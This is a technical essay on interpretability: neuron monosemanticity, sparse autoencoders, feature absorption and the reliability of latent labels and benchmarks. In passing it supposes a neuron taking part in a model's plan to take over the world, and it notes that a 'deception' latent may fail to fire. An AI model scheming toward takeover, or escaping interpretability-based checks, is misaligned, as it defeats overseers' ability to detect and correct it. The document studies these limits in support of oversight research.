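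His retrained networks provide broader evidence. In the original InceptionV1, almost none of the neurons in the last layer were easy to interpret, which he attributes to weak tools and to faults in the architecture that overloaded the later layers. With an improved architecture but the same model size and training data, he now judges 99–100% of the neurons in that layer easy to interpret. He also trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes. The smaller networks had broader neurons, such as one for many kinds of car where the larger networks had neurons for particular cars, but they did not merge unrelated things.

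The experiment with size is the most relevant to superposition because it changes how much room a network has, but it need not contradict *Toy Models of Superposition*. The features in the main toy experiments have nothing in common, so a toy network that runs short of room can't merge them into a broader concept. Real cars have much in common, and a network can save neurons by storing "car" instead of every model. How much superposition to expect in a real network therefore depends on how many of its concepts can be merged without much loss in performance, which the toy networks were not designed to measure.

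### From "iy" to "do it yourself"

Cammarata attributes most of the remaining mixing to what he calls recursive generalization, in which a neuron first learns to detect one thing and then, as training continues, related things. One neuron in a language model detected "iy", then "diy", and finally "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy". Each step is close to the one before, though the mixture might look arbitrary to someone who saw only the finished neuron.

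Superposition and recursive generalization would both give a neuron several jobs, so counting the jobs cannot decide between them. Under superposition, the jobs can be unrelated and share a neuron because they seldom occur together, whereas under recursive generalization each job grows out of another. A determined observer can connect nearly any two things by a chain of small steps, so recursive generalization is convincing only where someone has watched the steps happen during training. Cammarata writes that watching them has become easier and that the pattern holds wherever he has looked, including in the least legible neurons he could find in a retrained copy of the original InceptionV1.

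Some neurons also seem to respond to unrelated inputs that turn out to have something in common. Cammarata describes a neuron in a large language model that fired for "pr", for seemingly random strings in web addresses and for some Bengali text. The strings were encoded words containing "pr".

The "pr" and "iy" neurons should be judged differently. The "pr" neuron has one meaning that was hard to see. We can explain how the "iy" neuron's meanings came together, but "iy" is still a poor label for a neuron that fires on "do it yourself", because explaining how a neuron came to combine meanings doesn't make it selective.

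### Why 90% is not comparable with 1.7%

Cammarata's estimate for Qwen3-32B, a large language model from Alibaba, drew the most attention. In preliminary audits, roughly 90% of "neuron poles" had one main function, often with minor related ones. About 7% had two related functions, and about 2–4% were not yet understood. He contrasts these numbers with two results from 2023, when researchers could make sense of very few neurons.

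| Model and year of the result | What was counted | Criterion | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small one-layer model, 2023 | Neurons | A rater's score from 0 to 14 | Median of 0 |
| GPT-2 XL, 2023 | Neurons | A written description predicts the activations | 1.7% |
| GPT-2 XL, 2026 | 500 random neurons | One main meaning | About 70% |
| Qwen3-32B, 2026 | Neuron poles | One main job | About 90% |

*Towards Monosemanticity* (2023), by Bricken, Templeton and colleagues at Anthropic, reports a median score of 0 for neurons. A score of 0 meant that the rater could not form any hypothesis about the neuron. At least half the neurons must therefore have scored 0, but the median doesn't show how well the best ones did, and the model had only one layer.

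The 1.7% comes from *Language Models Can Explain Neurons in Language Models* (Bills and colleagues, 2023), which describes an OpenAI project that Cammarata started. GPT-4 was given passages where a neuron fired strongly and wrote a short description of the neuron. A language model then used only that description to predict the neuron's value at each word, and the score measured how closely the predictions followed the real values. About 5,200 of GPT-2 XL's 307,200 neurons passed on the most generous version of the score. A neuron could fail because it had several meanings, but also because GPT-4 described it badly or the predictions were poor. The 1.7% is therefore closer to a minimum than to an estimate of the share of neurons that have one meaning.

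The 2026 figures use a looser criterion, which is whether a neuron or pole has one main job. A neuron can meet it and still fail the 2023 test, for instance if its offshoots account for many of its weaker activations. GPT-2 XL's figure rose from 1.7% in 2023 to about 70% in the 2026 result that Hindustan Times reported. The model is the same in both years, so the rise has to come from better tools and the looser criterion. Sampling error is too small to explain it, at about four percentage points either way for 500 neurons. Nobody has yet published a figure that separates the effect of the tools from that of the criterion.

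It also makes a difference whether we count neurons or their poles, the positive and negative directions in which a neuron can be active. The activation of a neuron in GPT-2 XL hardly goes below zero. In newer models such as Qwen3-32B, a neuron computes two totals, passes one of them (the gate) through a nonlinearity and multiplies the results. If the gate is 3 and the other total is 2, the activation is about 5.7. If the other total is −2, the activation is about −5.7, so the neuron can be strongly active in either direction.

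A neuron's two poles can reasonably be described separately, because they push the residual stream in opposite directions. But the share of clean poles can be higher than the share of neurons with one meaning. In the two-neuron example, the second neuron has a clean positive pole for cars and a clean negative pole for pianos, so it would count as two successes even though it stands for two unrelated things. If 90% of poles have one main function, and a neuron's two poles are independent in this respect, only 81% of neurons have two clean poles.

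Cammarata says that the number depends on the threshold for weak activations and on what counts as "one thing". A neuron for Donald Trump responds strongly to Trump and more weakly to MAGA hats and people connected with him. Similarly, a neuron for the Titanic responds more weakly to voyages in general and to steam engines. The Titanic neuron also responded to text that seemed unrelated, but often the next word was "boat", which his tool had missed because it looked only at the preceding text. In small samples that he examined more closely, about 97% of neurons were not arbitrary mixtures, judging by their strong activations. This higher number supports a weaker claim, because a neuron that responds to a mixture of related things also counts as non-arbitrary.

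Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, thinks the essay defines a single-meaning neuron too loosely. According to IBTimes UK, several of its examples still look polysemantic to him, and he called the work interesting but "not a significant update to the big picture of interpretability". He has a strong case on the definition. A neuron that responds to steam engines can still count as a neuron for the Titanic under "one main job with related offshoots", even though that response would lower its score on the selectivity test.

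Even if every neuron had one meaning, there could still be superposition elsewhere in the network. The 307,200 neurons of GPT-2 XL all add their outputs to a residual stream that is only 1,600 numbers wide. If more than 1,600 neurons carry separate features, the directions they write cannot all be at right angles. Researchers would not need to untangle single-meaning neurons, but they would still face overlapping directions when reading the residual stream.

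### What happens when strong activations are tested

A fuller technical paper, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, followed on 10 November. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), including Cammarata, studied the neurons of Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. This is a mixture-of-experts model, which divides many of its neurons into blocks called experts and selects only a few blocks for each word. Their claims are more cautious than the essay's. They concede that some neurons are "genuinely polysemantic", and argue that a neuron's important activations serve a small number of functions that a short description can capture.

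They define those functions by a neuron's connections: which earlier neurons drive it and which later ones use its output. They then group similar functions into "modes". Most neurons have a single mode or one that matters far more than the rest. A neuron for Colorado, for example, has a rare second mode for tornadoes. This method is better than grouping texts by how similar they look, because it includes how the network uses the neuron. It also partly answers the objection, reported by Head Topics, that understanding a network requires explaining how its neurons work together.

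To find out which activations matter, Tigges and colleagues set the weakest 92.2% of the expert neurons' activations to zero at each step. The model's loss, which measures how far off its predictions are, rose by only 2.9%. This supports their decision to concentrate on strong activations. But the loss is averaged over ordinary text, so a weak activation that matters in one sentence in ten thousand would hardly affect it.

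They then gave a language model the written description of a neuron and put the description through three tests:

- The model could tell text on which the neuron fires from random text with 95% accuracy.
- It could estimate the neuron's value word by word. When these estimates replaced the strong activations of a deleted neuron, they repaired 73% of the damage that was possible to repair.
- It could write new text that made the neuron fire more strongly than anything in a collection of 10 billion words or word fragments.

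The first result is the least informative, because random text is an easy comparison, as pianos were for the "dog" direction. The 73% result is much better evidence because it tests the description and the neuron's use together. A description unrelated to what the neuron contributes would repair little. The third result shows that the description identifies something that strongly activates the neuron, but other things may activate it too.

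None of the three would reliably reveal a rare second function, which is relevant to Nanda's other objection. He worries, as Hindustan Times reported, that researchers may make sense of some of what a neuron does without any guarantee of a complete picture. In his example, a neuron for pointed objects could be part of a plan to take over the world when it fires together with one for socks. Such rare cases matter a great deal to anyone who wants to conclude that a neuron is never involved in something dangerous, though they hardly affect an attribution such as "this neuron responds to Colorado".

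*LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) independently checked the result on weak activations by measuring how many neurons each of 23 open models had to keep to limit the rise in loss to the same 2.9%. These are early results from a little-known group, but they cover far more models than the Goodfire paper. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed for each word or word fragment fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the number needed rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000 because the largest model has 36 times as many neurons. The number also rose with size in the other three model families that don't use a mixture of experts.

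So larger models are proportionally sparser, but explaining each step still takes more neurons. inneratom-ai also found that the Goodfire paper's rule keeps about 18% of the active neurons in Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, not 7.8%, when the count includes an expert that the model uses for every word. In two other mixture-of-experts models, neurons looked selective largely because the models had already sent similar words to the same expert. These findings suggest that results from one model's experts may not carry over to other models, and that even 286,000 correct labels would fall far short of explaining a single word. Neither finding shows that a particular label is wrong. The group plans to test the 90% figure next.

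### One output, several occasions

A neuron that fires on unrelated inputs may still make the same contribution every time, because its activation multiplies one fixed list of numbers, which the layer adds to the residual stream. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, therefore labelled neurons by what they add as well as by what makes them fire. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct promotes the word "John" both in a prompt about the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and in another about the author of the fourth Gospel. The neuron looks polysemantic from its inputs alone, and an automatic description based on when it fires does not mention the name.

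In the cases Shone and Dunlap sampled, a neuron added two unrelated concepts together about 1% of the time or less. In the "John" example, though, what the neuron adds is arguably a word. The apostle and the software share only their name, so the evidence supports saying that the neuron promotes the word "John", but not that it represents the apostle. Shone and Dunlap also note earlier work in which the explanation of a neuron changed with the collection of texts. A second analysis might therefore give the same neuron a different label, though what the neuron adds, at least, does not depend on the choice of texts.

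Neurons for single concepts may thus be fairly common, but a concept may still have more than one neuron. Shone and Dunlap usually had to change many neurons to make a model get a fact wrong, though most of those neurons stood for something related to the fact. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (2026), they used selected neurons to detect harmful text. The neurons generally did better than a keyword search and usually worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples. One likely reason is that such a classifier can combine information from many neurons, including some that nobody would have picked by their labels.

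In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found that about a hundred neurons, a group small enough to study, were enough to control whether a model made its verbs agree with their subjects. Single neurons also reappear in the dictionaries that were meant to replace them. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) found that many latents in transcoders, which use a large dictionary of latents to imitate what a layer computes, matched single neurons. The remaining latents included many interpretable concepts that had no neuron of their own, but these latents varied from one training run to the next.

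## How does a sparse autoencoder extract features?

To find a concept that has no neuron of its own, a researcher has to look for a direction, and a layer has infinitely many. A probe finds one direction at a time, and only for a concept the researcher has already thought of. Researchers first probed the Othello network for "black" and "white", for example, when "mine" and "yours" worked much better. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) learns a dictionary of directions at once and needs no labels.

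An SAE breaks a network's activations down into sums of a few patterns from a large set. Researchers did the same with natural images in the 1990s. Their results matched the activity of cells in the visual cortex surprisingly well, according to the survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026).

### Encoding and decoding an activation

Extracting features starts with collecting activations. In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) ran a small language model on 40 million passages and sampled the activation of its neuron layer at 250 tokens (words or parts of words) in each. This gave them 10 billion activations, and they trained the sparse autoencoder on about 8 billion of them.

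The SAE encodes each activation as a list of latent values, and decodes that list back into an activation:

*f* = ReLU(*E*(*x* − *c*) + *b*)

*x*′ = *Df* + *c*

- *x* is the activation, a list of *n* numbers, and *x*′ is the SAE's reconstruction of it.
- *f* is the list of *m* latent values, where *m* is usually much larger than *n*.
- *E*, the encoder, has a row of *n* weights for each latent, and *b* has a constant for each latent.
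- *D*, the decoder or dictionary, has a column of *n* numbers for each latent. This column is the latent's direction, and its length is 1.
- *c* is a list of *n* constants that the SAE subtracts at the start and adds back at the end.

Training adjusts *E*, *D*, *b* and *c* to make this loss as small as possible, averaged over all the activations:

loss = ‖*x* − *x*′‖² + λ(*f*₁ + *f*₂ + … + *f*ₘ)

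The first term is the squared error of the reconstruction. The second, the L1 penalty, is the sum of the latent values multiplied by λ, which sets the penalty's weight relative to the reconstruction error. The penalty keeps most latents at zero most of the time, whereas without it the SAE could use hundreds of latents for every activation.

The readout in the two-neuron layer for cats, cars and pianos works like a small SAE. For a picture of a cat, with activation (1, 0), the readout gave 1 for the cat and 0 for the car and the piano. Decoding multiplies the cat's direction by 1 and returns (1, 0), so the error is zero and the loss is λ. We chose the three directions in that example, whereas an SAE has to find them from the activations alone.

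The penalty adds up the latents' values instead of counting active latents because training works by small adjustments. A small change in a latent's value usually leaves the count unchanged, so the count can't guide those adjustments. The columns of *D* need a fixed length because otherwise halving every latent value and doubling every column would halve the penalty without changing the reconstruction.

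Other methods can search for the best sparse code for each activation separately, and may find better codes than an SAE does. Bricken and colleagues preferred an SAE partly because it can handle billions of activations. They also worried that a stronger method might recover features that the model cannot access. An SAE's encoder is built much like a layer of the model, so the model could plausibly read whatever the encoder can. That makes it more likely that the model uses a latent, but it isn't evidence that the model does.

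### Variants and transcoders

The L1 penalty has an unwanted side effect. Suppose λ is 0.2 and the activation is the cat's, (1, 0). If the cat latent has the correct value of 1, the loss is 0.20. If it has the value 0.9, the error is 0.01 and the penalty 0.18, so the loss falls to 0.19. The SAE therefore learns to report too little of everything, an effect that researchers call shrinkage. Several later designs change how the SAE keeps latents inactive:

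- TopK keeps the *k* largest latent values for each activation and sets the rest to zero.
- JumpReLU gives each latent a learned threshold, sets values below it to zero and leaves values above it unchanged.
- BatchTopK applies the limit to a whole batch of activations, so that some can use more than *k* latents and others fewer.
- Matryoshka SAEs contain smaller dictionaries nested in larger ones, and each has to reconstruct the activation by itself, which encourages the smallest to hold the most general concepts.

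An SAE is trained to reconstruct the activation it receives, while a transcoder is trained to predict a layer's output from its input. A transcoder's latents therefore represent steps in the layer's computation. An SAE trained on the layer's output might have a latent for "dog", but it would not show how the layer got from its input to "dog". A transcoder shows this approximately, because its encoder weights show which inputs activate the latent.

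### When a combined latent is cheaper

Neither term of the loss involves concepts. Researchers hope that the sparsest accurate code will give each concept its own latent, but it doesn't always.

Suppose the cat's direction is A and the car's direction is B, both of length 1 and 120 degrees apart. A picture with both a cat and a car has the activation A + B, which is (1/2, √3/2) and also has length 1. A dictionary with one latent for A and one for B needs both at a value of 1 to reconstruct this activation, so its penalty is 2λ. A second dictionary also has a third latent that points along A + B. It can use that latent alone, at a value of 1, for a penalty of λ. Both reconstructions are perfect, so the dictionary with the combined latent has the lower loss on this picture.

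A simple encoder can do this by setting each latent's value to ReLU(2*r* − 1), where *r* is the activation's projection onto the latent's direction.

| Picture | Cat latent | Car latent | Combined latent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cat only | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Car only | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Cat and car | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The cat latent now does not activate on a picture that contains a cat. A researcher who looked at the pictures that activate it most strongly would see only cats and have no reason to doubt the label.

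The angle between A and B affects how much a combined latent reduces the penalty, but not whether it does. If A and B are at right angles, A + B has length 1.41, so the penalty is 1.41λ instead of 2λ. Limiting the number of active latents, as TopK does, doesn't remove the incentive to combine concepts, because one latent still replaces two. But a combined latent takes up a dictionary entry, so it is worth having only if the two concepts occur together often enough. Larger dictionaries have more room for such combinations.

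Real dictionaries contain many latents of this kind. In one of their larger dictionaries, Bricken and colleagues found over a hundred latents that mainly responded to "the" in different contexts, such as physics. They thought the L1 penalty might be pushing the SAE too far towards sparsity, but they also suspected that the model itself represents such combinations to some extent. With separate features for "the" and for physics, the model could only add its predictions of words that tend to follow "the" to its predictions of words that are common in physics. A combined feature would let it predict more sharply which nouns follow "the" in physics.

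The loss favours a combined latent whether or not the model has a matching feature, so finding such a latent in a dictionary does not show that the model has the feature. A better test would be whether the rest of the model responds differently to the combination than to the two parts added together.

### How latents get labels

A trained SAE provides directions and values for its latents but doesn't name them. Researchers usually label latents by having a language model describe the texts on which each one is most active, as Bills and colleagues did for neurons. But a latent that seems to have one meaning at its highest values can respond to other things at lower ones.

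The label therefore needs a score. Bricken and colleagues had Claude, Anthropic's language model, use only the label to predict a latent's value on 540 tokens it had not seen. They drew half of the passages from across the latent's whole range of values. They then compared the predictions with the real values by rank correlation, which is 1 if both put the tokens in the same order. Suppose the real values on four tokens are 9, 6, 2 and 1, and the predictions 8, 9, 3 and 0. Only the first two tokens are in the wrong order, so the score is 0.8. In the study, latents scored clearly higher than neurons.

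They also tested whether the description matched the latent's effect on the model's output. Claude had to use the description to distinguish words that the latent made more likely from random words. It was right 74% of the time for latents and 58% for neurons, where guessing would give 50%. The SAE's training did not use these effects, so the result is less likely to be a by-product of the method. But at 74% accuracy, many labels may still describe when a latent is active without describing what it does.

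*Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly et al., 2024) used a simpler score. A language model read passages on which a latent was active and rated how well the label fitted, from 0 for irrelevant to 3 for a clean match. This measures precision but not recall, because it leaves out passages where the latent should have been active but was not. A high score also does not prove that an SAE has found the model's own features, since SAEs with partly random weights got similar label scores in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin et al., 2026).

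### More than 4,000 latents from 512 neurons

Two groups developed SAEs for language models in parallel in 2023. One published its results as *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (Huben, Cunningham and colleagues, 2024). Bricken's group at Anthropic chose a transformer with a single layer of 512 neurons because it took few resources to study in detail. The group's main dictionary had 4,096 latents, but it set aside 460 that were never or almost never active.

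One of the group, Adam Jermyn, then rated 162 randomly selected latents and neurons without knowing which was which. He gave scores of up to 14 for how confident, specific and consistent an interpretation he could form. He rated different ranges of activation separately, 412 in all, to avoid judging only the strongest examples. The median score was 12 for latents and 0 for neurons. A gap that wide is unlikely to be due to chance or one rater's taste, although a second rater from outside the group would have made the result more convincing.

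The high ratings might have reflected patterns in the text instead of anything the model had learned. To check, the group shuffled the model's weights and trained a new SAE on the resulting activations. Many of the new latents each responded to a single token, and the group could make little sense of the rest. So training had given the activations structure that the text alone did not provide.

The most thorough case study was of a latent for Arabic script. This script makes up 0.13% of the training tokens but 81% of the tokens on which the latent was active. The share was 98% at activations above 5 and 25% at the weakest activations. The latent therefore passes the test for information and, at high activations, the test for selectivity. Its recall is weaker, because it was inactive on several instances of the prefix "al-" where another latent for Arabic was active.

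The latent also passes the test for use. When Bricken and colleagues ablated it on real Arabic text, the model became worse at predicting Arabic tokens. They then fixed the latent at its highest value while the model continued a list of numbers. They report that, for the latents they tried, the text produced matched the latent's label. This amounts to the reverse test for misrepresentation, in which a false signal leads to the corresponding mistake. A mistake the model made without intervention would be stronger evidence.

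To test reproducibility, the group trained a second model from a different random start and trained a separate SAE on it. One latent in the new dictionary had values that correlated at 0.91 with those of the original Arabic latent. This is a demanding test, since both the model and the SAE were new. But the group had picked the Arabic latent because it was easy to analyse, and one good match is little evidence of how much of the original dictionary would reappear.

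No single neuron could replace the latent. Its direction gave noticeable weight to 27 neurons, and the neuron that correlated most with it responded to a mixture of non-English languages. In a comment published with *Towards Monosemanticity*, Neel Nanda reported the same pattern when he repeated the work on another one-layer model. About 4% of his latents were well described by one neuron and another 4% by two to ten, while the other 92% were spread over many.

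Bricken and colleagues tested how much of the layer the dictionary captured by replacing the layer's activations with the SAE's reconstructions. The model kept 79% of the benefit it normally got from the layer, and 94.5% with a dictionary of 131,072 latents. These figures measure the dictionary as a whole and don't depend on whether the labels given to its latents are correct.

### The Golden Gate Bridge latent

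It was unclear whether the method would work on a model people actually used. Templeton and colleagues trained three SAEs on the residual stream halfway through Claude 3 Sonnet, with about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million latents. On average, fewer than 300 latents were active for each token. The reconstructions accounted for at least 65% of the variation in the activations, leaving up to 35% unexplained.

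The most famous latent came from the largest dictionary, and nearly all of its strongest activations were on references to the Golden Gate Bridge. Templeton and colleagues gave the model the first sentence of the bridge's Wikipedia article in several languages, including Chinese, Greek, Japanese, Korean, Russian and Vietnamese. This latent had the highest average activation of all in each language. It was also active on photographs of the bridge, although the SAE was trained only on text. These results are good evidence that the latent's content is the bridge and not its English name.

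The label fits less well when the latent is weakly active. *Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity* objects that most of the latent's activations have nothing to do with the bridge, and that naming latents after their strongest examples gives a false sense of security. Templeton and colleagues acknowledge that the latent also activates more weakly on other San Francisco landmarks, similar bridges and other monuments, but reply that strong activations affect behaviour most. For a one-layer model this follows almost directly from the mathematics, but Bricken and colleagues concede that they have no conclusive argument for larger models. The latent therefore passes the test for selectivity only above some activation threshold, and a monitoring system that treated every activation as a mention of the bridge would raise many false alarms.

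The evidence that the model uses the bridge latent is the steering experiment, in which the model produced text identifying itself as the bridge. The researchers had fixed the latent at ten times its highest normal value, so this is weaker evidence than ablating the Arabic latent on ordinary text. Templeton and colleagues also trained only one dictionary of each size, so they could not test whether the latent was reproducible. The bridge latent passes the test for information and, with a threshold, the test for selectivity. The other three tests remain unresolved.

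The evidence of use is stronger for some less famous latents in the same model. One was active on the names of functions that add numbers in computer code. It was active for a function that added its inputs and for one that only called another function to do the adding, but not for one that multiplied its inputs. When the researchers raised the latent to five times its maximum activation on code that multiplied 1 by 2, the model output 3 instead of 2 and described the function as returning a sum. The test for misrepresentation requires a specific mistake of this kind, though the researchers again induced this one.

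Templeton and colleagues also tested the effect of latents at their ordinary values. They gave the model the prompt "John says, 'I want to be alone right now.' John feels", to be continued with "sad" or "happy", and set each active latent to zero in turn. The two latents that contributed most to "sad" were one for wanting to be alone and one for sadness. Some of the most active latents, such as one for the word "alone", mattered less, so a latent's value is a poor guide to how much it affects the model's output.

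Even 34 million latents did not cover all of Claude 3 Sonnet's knowledge. About 65% of the latents were never active in a sample of 10 million tokens, which left about 12 million in use. The model could list every London borough, but Templeton and colleagues found latents for only about 60% of them. Whether a concept had its own latent depended mostly on how often it appeared in the training text. Templeton and colleagues estimated that a dictionary would need about a billion active latents to include a concept mentioned once in a billion tokens.

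A model may represent a concept even if no single latent corresponds to it, and the reconstruction may still contain that concept. For example, a latent for large cities that are not capitals and another for places in New York State would together pick out New York City, though neither could be labelled "New York City".

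## Do the labels given to extracted features hold up under test?

A label based on a latent's strongest activations can look right even if the latent misses many instances of the concept. Researchers can find these misses only if they already know where the concept occurs in the data.

### Detecting, separating and approximating a concept

Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation*, treat a concept as a set of inputs. The concept "starts with S" is the set of all words that start with S. A latent also picks out a set, namely the inputs on which it is active, and a label is right to the extent that the two sets agree. Zhang and colleagues distinguish three levels of agreement:

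- A latent detects a concept if it is active on every instance in the data, whatever else it is active on.
- It separates the concept if it is active on every instance in the data and on nothing else there.
- It approximates the concept if the two sets nearly coincide across all possible activations, including those that no input in the data produces.

Suppose we try a latent labelled "starts with S" on 1,000 words, of which 100 start with S.

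| | Starts with S | Starts with another letter |
|---|---|---|
| Latent active | 80 | 20 |
| Latent silent | 20 | 880 |

This latent does not detect the concept, because it misses 20 words. But detection alone means little, since a latent that was active on all 1,000 words would detect the concept perfectly. On separation, the latent is wrong about 40 words, or 4%, but a latent that was never active would be wrong about only 10%. Researchers therefore often report F1, the harmonic mean of precision and recall. Both are 80% here, so F1 is 0.80, while the latent that is never active scores 0.

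In an SAE with a plain ReLU, each latent is active on everything to one side of a flat boundary, and that region extends far beyond the data. A latent that only approximates a concept can therefore identify it perfectly in one collection of text and still activate on other kinds of text where the concept is absent.

### Why the S latent is silent on "short"

In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) tested labels on a task with a clear right answer, identifying a word's first letter. They gave Gemma-2-2B, a small language model from Google, examples such as "tartan has the first letter: T" and had it continue the pattern for a new word. For each letter, they trained a linear probe on the residual stream, then looked for the latent whose encoder weights were closest in direction to the probe. One latent, or at most a few, stood out for every letter.

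In an SAE with about 16,000 latents, latent 6510 best matched words that start with S, with an F1 of 0.81. It was active on most of these words but not on "short", although the probe classified that word correctly and the model could spell it. Latent 1085, which responds to "short", "SHORT" and other variants, was active instead.

The separate latent for "short" is a fault in the dictionary only because it had also taken over the information about the first letter. Its direction had a cosine similarity of 0.12 with the S probe (1 means the same direction and 0 a right angle), about a fifth of the figure for latent 6510. But it was about five times as active, so it contributed about as much of the S direction. Ablating it on "short" affected the model's choice of letter far more than ablating any other latent. After Chanin and colleagues removed the S component from the latent's direction,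 ablating what was left had no significant effect.

They call this feature absorption and trace it to the sparsity penalty, which is lower for one combined latent than for two separate ones, as it was for a picture with both a cat and a car. If the "short" latent points along the sum of "starts with S" and whatever else the model represents about the word, it can reconstruct the activation without the S latent. The S latent still activates on "sun" and "sand". The combined latent for a cat and a car needed an extra place in the dictionary, but this one replaces the "short" latent, because "short" never occurs without its S.

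An experiment with artificial data supports this account. Chanin and colleagues trained an SAE with four latents on data built from four known, mutually perpendicular features. When the features occurred independently, the SAE recovered all of them. When feature 1 occurred only alongside feature 0, the latent for feature 0 did not activate if feature 1 was present, and the latent for feature 1 pointed along the sum of the two features. The SAE still recovered the other two features.

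Chanin and colleagues found absorption in every language-model SAE they tested, several hundred in all, and more of it in larger and sparser dictionaries. Their count is probably too low, because it includes a case only if the main latents are completely inactive and one other latent clearly has the largest effect. It also relies on ablation, which is of little use after layer 17 of Gemma-2-2B because by then the model has moved the information about the letter to the end of the prompt.

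Absorption causes more trouble than neat splitting. One SAE had a latent for words starting with "L" and another for words starting with "l", and a researcher who finds both can use them together. With absorption, no one would guess the gap at "short" from the latent's label. A latent labelled "deception" could have similar gaps. A researcher who ablated it on a case where it fails to fire would see no effect and might wrongly conclude that the model was not using the concept there.

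### "B near the start"

Zhang and colleagues repeated the first-letter task on 36 SAEs for the same model. For each SAE and letter, they took the most specific latent that was active on at least 70% of the tokens starting with that letter. The tokens that activated the latent roughly matched those starting with the letter in only 5% of cases. Most of the latents were too broad. The one for "b" was also active on "getBean" and "listBox", so "b near the start" would be a better label. A rule for "b" scored 0.93 on held-out tokens but had an F1 of only 0.55 on the whole vocabulary, presumably because the smaller sample contained few near misses.

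Zhang and colleagues also question whether absorption always involves a general concept and a special case of it. In one SAE, the S latent did not activate on 682 tokens that start with S, and 306 of those tokens activated a latent for the fragment "st". That latent was also active on "estanding", which does not start with S. Across the SAEs, almost all of the absorbing latents responded to some tokens that their letter's latent did not cover, and about half of the tokens they responded to started with other letters. Zhang and colleagues conclude that absorption can arise from two concepts that merely overlap. This is compatible with the artificial example, which shows that a hierarchy is enough to produce absorption but not that it is necessary.

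### 3,200 known features

In the first-letter task, we know which words start with S but not whether Gemma-2-2B has a single feature for that property. Korznikov and colleagues avoided this uncertainty by using synthetic features. They drew 3,200 random directions in 100 dimensions and built each activation from about 20 of them, at varying strengths. They then trained four types of SAE, each with 3,200 latents and a target of 20 active at a time, so the dictionaries had the right size and sparsity for the data.

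In the more realistic version, some features were far more common than others. Each of the four types explained about 71% of the variance in the activations. TopK recovered 43% of the features, while BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka recovered only 7–9%, nearly all of them among the most common. When every feature was equally common, TopK recovered 99.9%. The other three recovered almost none but still explained about 67% of the variance. With BatchTopK, for example, only 3 of the 3,200 features had a latent with a cosine similarity above 0.8.

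An SAE with 3,200 latents in 100 dimensions can reconstruct activations well even when its directions are wrong. For any activation, some latents will point roughly the right way, and 20 of those can add up to something close to it. Good reconstruction is therefore poor evidence that individual latents match features. We can't infer from this experiment what share of latents are wrong in a real dictionary, because the experiment's features were independent and real features are correlated. TopK's advantage may also be specific to the artificial data, since it did not carry over to real models.

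### Autoencoders with random parts

For real models, where nobody has a list of the true features, Korznikov and colleagues used a different check. They held part of each SAE at or near random values and trained the rest:

- With a frozen decoder, every latent keeps a random direction, and training only affects when it is active.
- With a frozen encoder, a random projection determines which inputs activate a latent, and training can adjust only its threshold and its direction.
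- With a soft-frozen decoder, a latent's direction can move, but its cosine similarity with its random starting point must stay at 0.8 or above.

If the usual measures show that an SAE has found the model's features, a fully trained SAE should clearly beat all three. These are the results for BatchTopK SAEs on a middle layer of Gemma-2-2B:

| Measure | Fully trained | Soft-frozen decoder | Frozen decoder | Frozen encoder |
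|---|---|---|---|---|
| Variance explained | 0.85 | 0.79 | 0.57 | 0.48 |
| Probing with one latent | 0.72 | 0.66 | 0.69 | 0.64 |
| Causal editing | 0.72 | 0.73 | 0.55 | 0.64 |

The probing test picks the latent that best distinguishes, say, positive from negative reviews, and measures how accurately a classifier can tell them apart using that latent alone. Guessing would score 0.50. The editing test copies selected latent values from "Tokyo" to "Paris". A perfect edit changes the model's answer for the country Paris is in to Japan, but leaves its answer for the language spoken there as French. Korznikov and colleagues also had a language model use each latent's label to predict which passages activated the latent. Its accuracy was 0.90 for the fully trained SAE and about 0.87 for the soft-frozen one.

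In the paper's headline comparisons, the partly random SAEs scored 0.87 on labels, 0.69 on probing and 0.73 on editing, against 0.90, 0.72 and 0.72 for the fully trained SAEs. These figures make the partly random SAEs look slightly better than they are, because the probing score comes from the version with a frozen decoder and the editing score from the soft-frozen version, and neither version does well on both. Across all the models and layers tested, the fully trained SAEs were significantly better in 21 of 30 comparisons on probing and 20 of 30 on editing. Still, the margins are often small. The 0.03 gap in the headline probing scores is about as large as the standard deviation between training runs of the fully trained SAE.

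The directions in these soft-frozen SAEs are only partly random. At a cosine similarity of 0.8, a direction can combine a random part of length 0.8 with a learned part of length 0.6 (since 0.8² + 0.6² = 1), which is enough to give it a similarity of about 0.6 with almost any feature. But when Korznikov and colleagues tried a limit of 0.95, which reduces the learned part to 0.31 at most, the editing score fell only from 0.73 to 0.68 and the probing score from 0.66 to 0.64. So the freedom to adjust directions does not explain most of the result.

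A better explanation is that both tests let the researcher choose from 73,728 latents. In a dictionary that large, some latent will track almost any concept fairly well by chance. The editing test allows even more selection, because it trains a mask to choose which latents to copy.

These results undermine the common argument that a dictionary must contain the model's own features because it scores well. They do not show that the latents of trained SAEs are wrong, and Korznikov and colleagues present their work as a criticism of the evaluations, not of SAEs. An average over a dictionary also has little bearing on an individual latent with its own evidence, such as the Arabic latent, whose evidence included ablation on real Arabic text.

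The evaluations have other problems. Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, audited the measures in SAEBench, the most widely used collection of tests for SAEs. He checked whether each measure gave an SAE similar scores when repeated, matched the ground truth on synthetic data, and could distinguish stages of training. He recommends dropping two of the measures. The most reliable was a version of probing with a few latents, but even that was poor at separating variants of the same type of SAE.

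### Labels for a network that has learned nothing

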